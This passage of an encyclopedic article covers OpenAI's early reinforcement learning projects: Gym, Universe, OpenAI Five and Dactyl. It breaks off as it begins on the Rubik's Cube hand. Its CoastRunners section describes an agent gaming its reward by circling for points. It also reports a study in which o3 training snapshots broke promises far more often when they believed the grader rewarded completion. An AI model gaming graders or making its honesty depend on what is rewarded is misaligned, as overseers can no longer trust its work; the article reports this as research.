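# OpenAI's early research, 2016–2018: Gym, Universe, OpenAI Five and Dactyl

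## Gym and Universe: shared environments for training agents

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence developer in San Francisco that began in December 2015 as a small nonprofit laboratory. Its founders included Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Among the other founders, Greg Brockman was chief technology officer and Ilya Sutskever, who had come from Google, directed the research. In *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016), MIT Technology Review described the laboratory's purpose as pursuing big advances in AI and making them freely available.

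Most of OpenAI's well-known work from 2016 to 2018 was in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Four projects stand out: Gym, a toolkit of practice tasks; Universe, which turned ordinary computer programs into such tasks; OpenAI Five, a team of bots for the video game Dota 2; and Dactyl, a robot hand. Gym and Universe came first, both in 2016, and supplied tasks for learning systems to practise on.

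### The reinforcement learning loop

An RL system consists of an agent and an environment. The agent observes, acts and learns. The environment is the game, simulator or program in which the agent acts, and after each action it returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, such as one game. The agent follows a policy, a rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. In all the work described here, the policy is a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

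In CartPole, one of the simplest tasks in Gym, a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged to its top. At each step, the agent receives four numbers, which give the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn, and pushes the cart left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for each step, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far or the cart runs off the track. The agent starts with no knowledge of physics and pushes more or less at random. With training, pushes that tend to precede longer runs become more likely.

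In Gym the whole exchange comes down to two functions, `reset` and `step`:

```
observation = env.reset()
done = False
while not done:
    action = policy(observation)
    observation, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
```

`reset` puts the environment in a starting state and returns the first observation. `step` takes one action and returns the next observation, the reward, a true-or-false flag that marks the end of the episode, and a dictionary of diagnostic information. Time in the environment advances only when the agent calls `step`, so the agent can take any amount of time to choose each action.

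Theorists treat the same loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the environment has a hidden state *s* and the agent sees only an observation that depends on it. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Gym's successor, relates this process to the two calls that let a program serve as an environment for agents. `reset` draws a state from a starting distribution and returns an observation of it. `step` takes an action *a*, draws a new state *s′* from the transition function *T(s, a)*, and returns an observation of *s′* with the reward *R(s, a, s′)*.

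### What Gym standardised

When OpenAI released Gym's public beta in April 2016, it said two problems were slowing reinforcement learning research. Existing collections of tasks lacked variety and were often hard to set up. Researchers also often defined the same task differently, and a small change in the reward or the permitted actions can make a task far easier or harder. Image recognition researchers could measure their progress on ImageNet, a large shared set of labelled photographs. The closest equivalent for reinforcement learning would be a large and varied set of environments. Gym's first release included toy problems such as CartPole, Atari games, the board game Go and simulated robots.

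*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) explains that Gym standardised the environment but not the agent, because a standard agent would have suited one style of learning and hindered another. Some algorithms learn after every step, taking in the observation, the reward and the end-of-episode flag together, while others collect a batch of experience before computing an update.

OpenAI gave each Gym environment a version number and raised it whenever the environment's behavior changed, for example from CartPole-v0 to CartPole-v1, so that researchers would not compare scores from two different tasks under one name.

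Brockman and colleagues' third choice was to have researchers report both an algorithm's final performance and its sample complexity. Final performance is the average reward per episode once learning is over. Sample complexity is how much experience the algorithm needs to reach a given level, such as the number of episodes before it passes 90% of what a very heavily trained agent can achieve. They wanted both because anyone can raise the final score by using more computation, which makes the result "a comparison of computational resources rather than algorithm quality". Counting episodes does not entirely remove the effect of computation, since an algorithm can also do more calculation on each episode. The warning about computation is striking because OpenAI would soon treat more of it as the main way to get better results.

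The fourth choice was to ask for write-ups instead of holding a contest. In ordinary supervised learning, benchmark organisers hold back the answers to a test set. Gym researchers trained and scored their agents on the same environment, so an algorithm tuned to the quirks of one task could look better than it was. Running everyone's code on unseen environments would have been expensive. OpenAI's website therefore showed scoreboards but asked each contributor for the code, the parameters and a description that would let others reproduce the result and judge whether it was overfitted.

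### From Gym to Gymnasium

Gym spread quickly, but OpenAI did not keep up its maintenance. According to the Farama Foundation (2022), a nonprofit that maintains open-source RL software, maintenance dwindled and then stopped in late 2020, and OpenAI gave the foundation's volunteers control of the code in early 2021. By then, Gym often failed to install. Yet by October 2022 it had been downloaded more than 43 million times, and more than 32,000 projects on GitHub relied on it. That month the foundation announced Gymnasium, its continuation of the library.

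Gymnasium is still used and actively developed. The latest version in the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* is 1.3.0, from 22 April 2026. It fixes a fault in a small taxi-driving task, so the maintainers renamed the task from version 3 to version 4, as the 2016 rule requires. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Gymnasium the standard interface for many RL environments.

The new maintainers' most consequential change was to the `done` flag. An episode can end because the task is over or because it reaches a time limit. In CartPole-v0, for example, an episode ends when the pole falls or after 200 steps, even if the pole is still upright. Gym set `done` to true in both cases and recorded the difference only in the extra diagnostic information, which most programmers never checked.

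The difference matters because of the way many RL algorithms learn. They keep an estimate *V(s)* of a state's value, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with each later reward shrunk by a further discount factor *γ* slightly below 1. After each step the algorithm moves its old estimate towards a target built from the reward *r* it has just received and its own estimate of what comes next:

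target = *r* + *γ* × *V(s′)*

If the task has really ended, there is no future reward to add, so the target is just *r*. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the estimated value of the next state is 50. The target should be 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5 if a time limit cut the episode off, but 1 if the pole fell. Code that checks only `done` computes 1 in both cases, so the agent learns that a well-balanced pole at step 200 is worth no more than a falling one. Worse, the agent's observations don't include the elapsed time, so the same observation gets a target of about 50 in the middle of an episode and 1 at the limit, and the estimate settles somewhere between the two.

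Gym 0.26 and all versions of Gymnasium return two flags, `terminated` for a task that has ended and `truncated` for one cut short by an outside limit. Only `terminated` removes the future term from the target. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the maintainers checked the first four Google results for a tutorial on a popular RL algorithm in July 2022 and found that only one handled the two cases correctly. They considered less disruptive fixes, such as a special flag that old programs could still treat as true or false, but rejected that flag because those programs would have kept running and computing the wrong target.

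A time limit counts as termination if it is part of the task. Towers and colleagues gave the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. The agent should drive as fast as possible if the finish is a termination, even if it would crash just past the line, but if the finish is a truncation, it learns to drive more slowly and safely, as though the race continued. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library for running environments with Google's JAX software, copies the two-flag design.

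### Universe: any program as an environment

Every environment in Gym needed someone to write it, or to adapt an existing game with access to its inner workings. On 5 December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, which was meant to do away with that work by having the agent use a computer as a person does. OpenAI, in *Universe* (2016), described the machinery, which works as follows:

1. The software starts a program inside a container, a sealed package that holds the program and everything it needs to run. For a browser game, a script in the container opens the page and clicks through the menus.
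2. A remote-desktop server in the container sends the agent the picture on the screen as an array of pixels, 1,024 by 768, up to 60 times a second.
3. The agent replies with keyboard and mouse events, for instance "press the up arrow", and the server passes them to the program.
4. A second connection carries the reward.

Researchers can read an Atari game's score straight from the machine's memory, but each browser game stores its score in its own way, which made rewards harder to obtain. Many browser games show the score on screen, but off-the-shelf text recognition struggled with fancy fonts and moving backgrounds. OpenAI therefore built a neural network to read the digits from the image and passed the result to the agent as its reward.

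Universe's first release included 1,000 games written for Flash, a browser plug-in, but only 100 of them had reward functions. It also had 80 small browser tasks called Mini World of Bits, which ranged from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in a mock email program. Electronic Arts, Microsoft Studios, Valve and others gave permission for agents to play some of their commercial games.

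Universe kept Gym's `reset` and `step`, but unlike a Gym environment, the program ran in real time whether or not the agent called `step`. The agent could not take what OpenAI called "thinking breaks" in its instructions for users, and it had to cope with delays that varied from moment to moment. Over the public internet, an observation took about 110 milliseconds to arrive, the agent needed 10 to choose an action, and the action took effect 30 milliseconds later. The total reaction time was about 150 milliseconds, compared with roughly 250 for a person.

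OpenAI used the Atari game Pong, in which scores run from −21 to +21, to test whether an agent could learn under these conditions. Its starter agent reached +17 after an hour of training, while people playing the same version scored only −11. The agent had an advantage because this version ran at four times the normal speed and mostly tested reflexes. Still, the test showed that an agent could learn precise movements through a remote desktop.

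OpenAI's larger goal was a single agent that could use its experience in one Universe environment to master unfamiliar ones quickly. The systems of 2016 were very poor at this kind of transfer, which means applying what was learned in one task or setting to another. In Scientific American's *Tech Giants Open Virtual Worlds to Bevy of AI Programs*, José Hernández-Orallo, who designs tests of machine intelligence at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, gave the example of a network that had learned to find its way around a maze but could no longer do so if the maze's colour changed. Training on a thousand different programs through one interface looked like the solution. Clark, an OpenAI employee, argued in his newsletter *Import AI* on launch day that environments and computation were replacing fixed datasets as what AI laboratories would compete over.

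### The boat that would not finish

One of the first lessons from Universe was that an agent can earn a high reward without doing the intended task. In the Flash game CoastRunners, the player races a boat around a course and scores points by hitting targets along the way. OpenAI assumed that the score would be a good enough proxy for winning the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes how the agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the course.

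The learning had worked correctly. The agent maximised its reward, but the reward was a poor measure of what its designers wanted. Clark and Amodei suggested that agents might learn from human demonstrations or from people's judgements of whole episodes, or infer from many other racing games that the goal is usually to finish the race. They added that each remedy could fail in its own way.

The problem has since become more elaborate in language models trained with RL. The boat repeated whatever had earned reward, with no concept of a grader, but a modern model can form beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its work, and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model and trained copies of each on invented documents. One set of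 documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means, and the other described a grader that rewards honesty. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

A snapshot from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the model's sensitivity to the grader grew during RL. The snapshots had received no safety training, so these percentages do not describe the o3 that the public used. But they show that this kind of training can produce a model whose honesty depends on what it thinks the grader rewards.

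### Why Universe ended

At launch, OpenAI promised a transfer benchmark for Universe "in upcoming weeks", but none seems to have appeared. According to XinReality's wiki article *OpenAI Universe*, OpenAI also didn't release the promised tools for adding new environments or the recordings of human play. In April 2018, it released a transfer benchmark that ran on Universe's replacement, Gym Retro. OpenAI marked the Universe code as deprecated.

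In *Retro Contest* (2018), OpenAI conceded that it had not been able to get good results from Universe and gave three reasons. The environments ran asynchronously from the agent, they could run only in real time, and reading the game's state off the screen was often unreliable. All three problems arose because Universe needed no access to a program's internals, which was also its appeal. The real-time limit alone was severe for algorithms that learn from tens of millions of attempts. At 60 frames a second, ten million frames take 46 hours in a single environment, while an emulator that waits for the agent can run as fast as the processor allows.

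Gym Retro dropped the goal of supporting any program and covered only old console games running in emulators, where the software could read scores from memory. Its first use was a contest on levels of Sonic the Hedgehog. Entrants could train on one set of levels for as long as they liked. OpenAI then gave their algorithms a hidden test, which Gym had lacked, with about 18 hours of play on each of several new levels. In OpenAI's own trials, practice on the training levels nearly doubled the test score of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the RL algorithm it had introduced in 2017, so transfer was large. People still did far better after two hours on the training levels and one hour on each test level. In OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) results that June, the winning team scored 4,692 out of a theoretical 10,000 with a tuned version of a baseline OpenAI had supplied.

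Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Universe's browser tasks, gave a harsher explanation of its failure in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called the whole period of RL on games "a misstep", one that the early OpenAI shared with much of the field. His own attempt to build an agent that operated web pages had at least aimed at useful work, he said, but it came "way too early". An agent that starts from nothing and presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has little to learn from. His agent lacked the representations that a neural network learns from large amounts of text. Developers now build the language model first and then train it to use a computer.

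Gym Retro fixed the slow and unreliable software, but the best contest entrants still got less than half of the possible score on new levels of a game their agents had been free to practise. Software had therefore not been the only problem. OpenAI also reported in *Gym Retro* (2018) that existing algorithms did well when rewards were frequent and quick reactions were enough, but badly when rewards were rare or the game required planning more than a few seconds ahead. The browser tasks had shown the same pattern in 2016. RL made no progress by exploring on some of them, and OpenAI solved those by training the agent to imitate recordings of people before it learned by trial and error. Karpathy recommends the same order on a larger scale.

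Universe's interface proved sound. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, also took screenshots as input and returned mouse and keyboard actions, using a model that had first learned from text and images. The Farama Foundation has taken over MiniWoB++, an extended version of the small browser tasks from 2016. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* repository has been a read-only archive since 29 May 2026.

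Karpathy's verdict on games is harder to judge from Universe, because the project spread its effort over a thousand games and its agents mastered few of them. While Universe was failing, others at OpenAI were putting far more computation into a single game, Dota 2.

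## OpenAI Five: learning Dota 2 by self-play

Universe's agents had worked from the picture on the screen. The Dota 2 project took its data directly from the game's software.

Dota 2 is a video game that Valve released in 2013. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, from a pool of 117. Players earn gold by killing enemy heroes and computer-controlled soldiers called creeps, and spend it on items that make their hero stronger.

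*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains why the game was hard for RL. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the agent made some 20,000 decisions in that time, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and has to guess at the rest. At each step, a hero has between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions, while a chess player has about 35.

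### The matches

OpenAI began with one-on-one Dota, a simpler form of the game that some tournaments include. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), in early June 2017 the bot could beat a tester who ranked above only 15% of players. By 10 August it had beaten two leading professionals, Arteezy by 10–0 and SumaiL by 6–0. The next day it beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, 2–0 on the main stage of The International, the game's biggest annual tournament. SlashGear's *OpenAI's Dota 2 Bot Defeats World's Best Pro Player* reported that Dendi gave up the second game soon after the bot got the first kill. At the time, OpenAI's founders were discussing funding.

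OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the announcement of the win, credited self-play, in which an agent trains against current and earlier versions of itself. People had helped a little more than that implied, because OpenAI had trained one opening manoeuvre separately and written the lists of items the bot could buy. When a professional beat the bot with an unusual early purchase, staff added that purchase to the training games. Other players also found weaknesses during more than 1,000 games at the same event. Some lured the creeps into chasing them around the map until the bot's tower fell, a situation unlike anything in its training.

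The five-on-five system, OpenAI Five, beat amateur teams in June 2018 under many restrictions on the game. On 5 August it won an exhibition match 2–1 against five very strong players, four of them former professionals. By then OpenAI had added an output that predicted the chance of winning, and used it to choose heroes by comparing 11 million possible line-ups (OpenAI, 2018). The predicted chance was 95% before the first game. Before the third, which OpenAI Five lost, it was 2.9% because the audience had deliberately picked a bad line-up for the system.

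OpenAI Five did worse at The International that month. On 22 August it lost to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, after about 51 minutes. The next day it lost in 45 minutes to a group of Chinese stars, whom PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* identified as Big God. Both teams trapped the bots in positions they had not learned how to escape.

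Days earlier, OpenAI had dropped its most helpful special rule, which gave each hero its own invulnerable courier. The couriers kept bringing healing items, so the heroes could attack constantly. Now the whole team shared one courier, which opponents could kill. In *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI said it did not blame this change and thought the system needed more training and fewer bugs. Staff had also spent the last days manually changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Berner and colleagues later listed these manual changes among their "bloopers".

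Between October 2018 and February 2019, OpenAI Five won all ten of its private games against three professional teams. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, in games of 38 and 21 minutes, becoming the first AI system to beat world champions at an esport. Two games alone are weak evidence that it was the better team, since an evenly matched team would win both a quarter of the time, but OpenAI Five had now won twelve straight games against professionals. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement since The International mainly to eight times as much training compute.

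### The network and its rewards

At each step, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers describing the heroes, creeps, buildings and items that a human player could see. Most of its network was an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next, so its actions could depend on what happened earlier in the game. The network had about 159 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

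Five copies of this network each controlled one hero. The copies had identical parameters, but each had its own memory and an extra input identifying its hero. Each copy chose an action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, and a target or position if the action needed one. The copies could not send each other messages.

The reward for winning came too late and too rarely for the agents to learn much from it alone, so OpenAI added rewards for events that players generally consider good. A win earned 5 points and destroying an enemy barracks earned 6, while a hero's death lost 1. Such added rewards can mislead an agent, as had happened with the CoastRunners boat. To stop the two teams from finding ways to collect points together, OpenAI subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's own, so that one team could gain only if the other lost.

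A setting called team spirit, written τ, controlled how much the heroes shared:

final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

If one hero earns 1 point and its four teammates earn nothing, the team average is 0.2. With τ at 0.3, the first hero receives 0.76 and the others 0.06 each. With τ at 1, all five receive 0.2. OpenAI started with a low τ, so that each hero got clear feedback on its own fighting, and raised it to 1 during training.

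In a small test, OpenAI removed the extra rewards and trained an agent only on whether it won or lost. The agent learned much more slowly but still reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating scale on which random play scored 0 and OpenAI's hand-programmed bot scored about 105. A gap of 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins about 80% of games.

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older versions, because an agent that plays only its latest version can forget how to beat strategies it no longer faces. It faced older versions more often if they could still win. OpenAI also varied the heroes' starting strength, their items and the health of Roshan, a powerful monster. Early agents had learned never to approach Roshan because they always lost, and weakening it gave them a chance to learn that killing it was worthwhile.

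### How PPO limits each update

PPO, the learning algorithm, makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse. The advantage, *A*, measures this difference. The probability ratio is the new policy's probability of taking the action divided by the old policy's. The product of the two is a natural quantity to maximise, but doing so with repeated updates on the same data can change the policy so much that it stops working.

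Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, removed the incentive for large changes with a clipped objective:

objective = min(ratio × *A*, clip(ratio, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − *ε* to 1 + *ε* with the nearest end of that range. Suppose the old policy chose an attack with probability 0.2 and the new one chooses it with probability 0.3, so the ratio is 1.5. If the advantage is 2 and *ε* is 0.2, the unclipped term is 1.5 × 2 = 3 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The objective uses the smaller value, 2.4. Raising the probability further would still give 2.4, so this term does not push the policy to raise it.

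If the attack had instead been a mistake, with an advantage of −2, the two terms would be −3 and −2.4. The smaller is now the unclipped term, −3, so the update still pushes the attack's probability back down. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a good action's probability past the limit, while keeping the full penalty when a bad action has become more likely.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks in Gym, on a scale where random play scored 0 and the best result 1. Clipping with *ε* at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 for the same method with no limit on changes to the policy. The best version that penalised large changes instead of clipping them scored 0.74. OpenAI Five also set *ε* to 0.2. PPO remains a reference point in training language models. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from PPO's objective and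 replaces the clipping.

### Rapid: playing and learning at the same time

OpenAI built a system called Rapid to run PPO on thousands of machines. It worked in a loop:

1. Tens of thousands of processor cores ran Dota 2 games, without graphics.
2. A separate pool of graphics processors (GPUs) ran the policy and sent back each hero's next action.
3. After every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, the game machines sent their data to a third pool, the optimisers, without waiting for the game to end.
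4. The optimisers, between 480 and 1,536 GPUs, each computed an update from a random sample of recent data, and applied the average of their updates.
5. After 32 such updates they published a new version of the policy, which the second pool downloaded.

OpenAI had wrapped Dota 2 as a Gym environment, so the game could wait for the agent to act before continuing, which the programs in Universe could not do. Rapid could also run any other Gym environment, and OpenAI reused it to train the robot hand Dactyl.

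*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) pointed out that PPO adjusted the network over stretches of only 16 steps, or about two seconds of play. Yet the agent learned to play games of up to an hour, which surprised the team. It could do so because the network also estimated the value of each situation. If a position tends to lead to victory ten minutes later, its estimated value rises, and actions that lead to that position then earn credit immediately.

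The discount factor *γ* determines how far ahead rewards count in training. Berner and colleagues defined the horizon as the game time per step divided by 1 − *γ*. By the end, *γ* was 1 − 1/6,300 and a step lasted 0.133 seconds, giving a horizon of 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. When they resumed training a skilled agent with different horizons, it won more often with longer ones, up to the 6 to 12 minutes they tested. OpenAI had expected such long games to require a new kind of algorithm, such as one that plans at several levels.

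### Surgery on a running agent

OpenAI Five trained from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, while Valve repeatedly updated the game and OpenAI revised the network. Researchers normally restart training after such changes because the old parameters no longer fit. OpenAI instead developed methods, which it called "surgery," for converting the old network into a new one that played equally well.

The simplest change to the network was to enlarge a layer. Engineers gave the new units random incoming weights but set their outgoing weights to zero, so the rest of the network received the same signals as before and the agent's play did not change. Further training could adjust the zero weights if the new units proved useful. The same method worked for adding new observations.

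This method failed for the LSTM, whose units feed back into themselves. If the new weights had been set to zero, all the new units would have stayed identical. When OpenAI doubled the LSTM three days after the losses at The International, it instead used small random values, the largest that did not noticeably weaken the agent. OpenAI often introduced new game rules and actions in a small share of training games and raised the share gradually, slowing down if the agent's rating fell.

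More than twenty surgeries succeeded. One of the last moved the agent to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG. To measure the downsides of surgery, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final code and no surgery. The main run had used about 770 petaflop/s-days by the OG match. (A petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day at a thousand trillion operations per second.) Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days, took two months and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

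Surgery had therefore left the agent well short of what the same code could achieve. But Rerun depended on ten months of discoveries about which settings and inputs worked. Berner and colleagues estimated that retraining for two months after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months. Both compute figures count only the optimisers, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost.

### What more machines and fresher data bought

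OpenAI measured the effect of scale in week-long runs about an eighth of Rerun's size. Its main test varied the batch size, the amount of play used for each update. Increasing the batch eightfold, from about 123,000 steps to 983,000, let the agent reach a rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast. Since a larger batch needed proportionally more machines, reaching that rating took about three times as much computation. The speedup grew as the agent improved, however, and 175 was far below the 254 of the version that beat OG, so the trade-off between time and computation may have been better later in training.

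The age of the data mattered more than the team had expected. At first, the game machines played whole games before sending any data, so some of it was hours old when the optimisers used it, and the resulting updates were often useless or harmful. In later tests, even a delay of a few minutes, or about eight policy versions, slowed learning significantly.

Reusing data also slowed learning. Learning took about twice as long when the optimisers used each piece of data two or three times. In a run that used each piece about six times, the agent never reached a rating of 75, which is well below the hand-written bot's. Some of this loss may have come from the test's design, which increased reuse by running fewer games and so also made the data less varied. Still, the result fits poorly with the claim by PPO's inventors that repeated updates on the same data were one of its advantages. OpenAI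 Five relied on generating some 45,000 years of play and using each piece of it about once.

### Was it superhuman?

Berner and colleagues claimed "superhuman performance", but OpenAI Five played a reduced game on terms that differed from a person's.

OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed a few items that let a player control several units at once. Berner and colleagues reported that training with 80 heroes slowed early learning by only about 20%. But when OpenAI trained the real agent with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, it reached only about the 95th percentile of players with the new heroes and was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the OG match.

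Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy, which abilities to improve and what the courier did. The team said that the agent would probably have played better if it had learned to do these things itself, and that it was already superhuman without learning them. That is plausible, but people still supplied part of the winning strategy.

OpenAI Five received exact data about every visible unit at once, whereas a person looks at one part of the map and clicks on units for details. OpenAI said that it wanted to study strategy, not vision, and that rendering every frame would have multiplied the computation required. It did not think the difference biased the results much. However, according to its change log, OpenAI removed some "cheating" observations on 18 August 2018, so the agent probably had information that a person would not have had when it won the exhibition match two weeks earlier.

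OpenAI Five reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with a typical 250 milliseconds for people in laboratory tests. Berner and colleagues added that people are probably slower during a real game, which would widen the agent's advantage and make the comparison less favourable to their case.

In August 2019, Canaan, Salge and colleagues argued in *Leveling the Playing Field* that no contest between a person and a machine can be completely fair. They cited the AI researcher Mike Cook, who had noticed in 2018 that the bots interrupted spells and combined abilities with a precision that seemed impossible for people, even though the bots' reaction times looked human. Canaan and colleagues did not object to using game data in research, but they denied that winning any single game could demonstrate human-level intelligence. They also asked whether both sides had practiced the same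 amount. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued more generally that developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill at a task without making a system any better at learning new ones, which is relevant to the bots' 45,000 years of training.

OpenAI tested the agent's robustness by letting the public play against it in an event called the Arena, from 18 to 21 April 2019. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. But people had abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play had properly begun. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or about 99.0%. This lower figure is conservative, since many players presumably left because they were losing.

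OpenAI Five's 42 losses came against 29 of the 3,193 teams. The first team to beat it was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, one team won ten games in a row by split-pushing, which means attacking buildings in different parts of the map instead of meeting the enemy in one large fight. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large fights, one of its main strengths, and this strategy avoided them.

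## Dactyl: a robot hand trained in simulation

Dactyl, which OpenAI announced on 30 July 2018, trained entirely in a simulator and then had to control a real robot hand, whose behaviour the simulator only roughly matched. OpenAI Five, by contrast, competed in the same game it trained in. Both projects used the PPO algorithm and the Rapid training system.

### The task and the reward

The robot was a Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints, and uses 20 motors to move them by pulling on tendons. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues noted in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) that the hand had been on sale since 2005 but that few people used it because it was hard to control.

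A researcher placed a block on the palm, and the software chose a random target orientation. The hand had to turn the block to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, and then the software set a new one. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or completed 50 rotations in a row.

The policy chose one of 11 settings for each motor about 12 times a second, based on the positions of the fingertips and the block and the rotation the block still needed. The fingertips had touch sensors, but OpenAI did not use them because their readings also varied with temperature and air pressure, and the simulator could not easily reproduce those effects.

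At each step of training, the reward was the reduction in the angle between the block and its target:

reward = angle before the step − angle after the step

Turning the block from 1.0 to 0.9 radians away from the target earned the agent 0.1 points, and letting it slip back to 1.0 lost 0.1. The agent therefore gained nothing by rocking the block back and forth, unlike the CoastRunners boat, which had gained by circling. Reaching the target earned an extra 5 points, and dropping the block brought a 20-point penalty.

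### Domain randomization

Learning by trial and error on the physical hand would have required years of practice. Rapid could generate about two years of simulated practice an hour, but the simulator treated every object as rigid. It could not model the soft rubber fingertips or the stretching of the tendons, and it only approximated the forces between finger and block. A policy tuned to the simulator was therefore likely to fail on the robot.

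OpenAI's solution was domain randomization, which trains the policy in many different simulations instead of one accurate one. A policy that works across these variations is more likely to work on the real hand. Other researchers had already used the method for drones and simpler robots. At the start of each episode, the software multiplied the masses of the block and the parts of the hand by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, friction by 0.7 to 1.3, and the block's dimensions by 0.95 to 1.05. It also imitated faults in the real equipment by adding noise to the measurements, delaying some motors by 80 milliseconds and occasionally pushing the block at random.

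A heavy block needs different handling from a light one, but a single observation doesn't show how heavy the block is, so OpenAI gave the policy a memory in the form of an LSTM. Masses and friction stayed the same throughout each episode, so the policy could infer the properties of the hand and block from its first movements and adjust.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested what the memory contained by trying to predict the block's size from it. After five seconds of simulated handling, they could tell whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. So the memory held information about the block's size, although this test alone does not show that the policy used it.

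A second neural network estimated the block's position and orientation from three ordinary cameras. OpenAI trained it only on computer-rendered images, with random lighting, colours and textures, and slightly different camera positions. Its average error was 2.7 degrees and 3.1 millimetres on images like those in training, and 5.0 degrees and 9.3 millimetres on real photographs. Dactyl still needed a laboratory motion-capture system to locate its fingertips.

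### What the robot trials showed

For each policy, OpenAI ran ten trials on the robot and counted the successful rotations in each. In simulation, the main policy reached a median of 50 rotations, the maximum.

| Policy on the physical hand | Median rotations | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Full randomization, block located by motion capture | 13 | 1–50 |
| Full randomization, block located by cameras | 11.5 | 1–46 |
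| No randomization | 0 | 0–6 |
| No randomization of physical properties | 2 | 1–7 |
| No memory in the policy, memory in the value network | 3.5 | 0–15 |
| No memory in either network | 3 | 0–15 |
| Full randomization, wrist joint locked | 28.5 | 9–50 |
| Octagonal prism instead of a block | 5 | 1–27 |

The value network in the table estimated future reward during training and played no part in controlling the robot.

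Randomizing the simulation made the agent more robust but lengthened its training. The agent needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task without randomization, and about 100 years to do equally well with it. In real time, training went from 1.5 hours to 50.

Ten trials are enough to show that randomization mattered. Six of the ten trials with full randomization beat the best trial without it, and OpenAI alternated between the two policies in case the robot's condition changed. The evidence that memory mattered is somewhat weaker, because OpenAI tested the policies in that comparison at different times, and repairs in between may have altered the hand.

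Ten trials are too few to measure smaller differences reliably. The main policy's scores were 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4 and 1, so one or two lucky trials could move the median by several rotations. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) concluded that cameras worked nearly as well as motion capture. That may be true, but with scores this scattered, medians of 11.5 for cameras and 13 for motion capture are also consistent with a substantial gap in either direction.

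The same announcement described Dactyl's performance on the prism as high after further training with that shape, although the median was only 5. With a sphere, Dactyl managed at most a few rotations in a row, perhaps because OpenAI had not randomized how objects roll. The hand broke often, most frequently at the wrist joint that carried the most weight, and the edges of objects sometimes caught in screw holes that the simulator lacked. For a while, one engineer got much better results than his colleagues from the same policy because his faster laptop masked a timing bug.

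A year later, after improving both the hardware and the simulator, OpenAI put the original policy back on the robot, and the policy's median fell from 13 to 2. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, presumed that these changes caused the drop. They also trained a new policy on the updated system with the 2018 randomization ranges, and its median was 1. The first Dactyl had therefore depended on months of adjusting the simulator by hand to suit one robot, which is much of the work that domain randomization was supposed to avoid.

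### The Rubik's Cube hand

OpenAI had been aiming since May 2017 to have the hand solve a Rubik's Cube. To get there it developed automatic domain randomization, which replaced the hand-picked ranges with a procedure:

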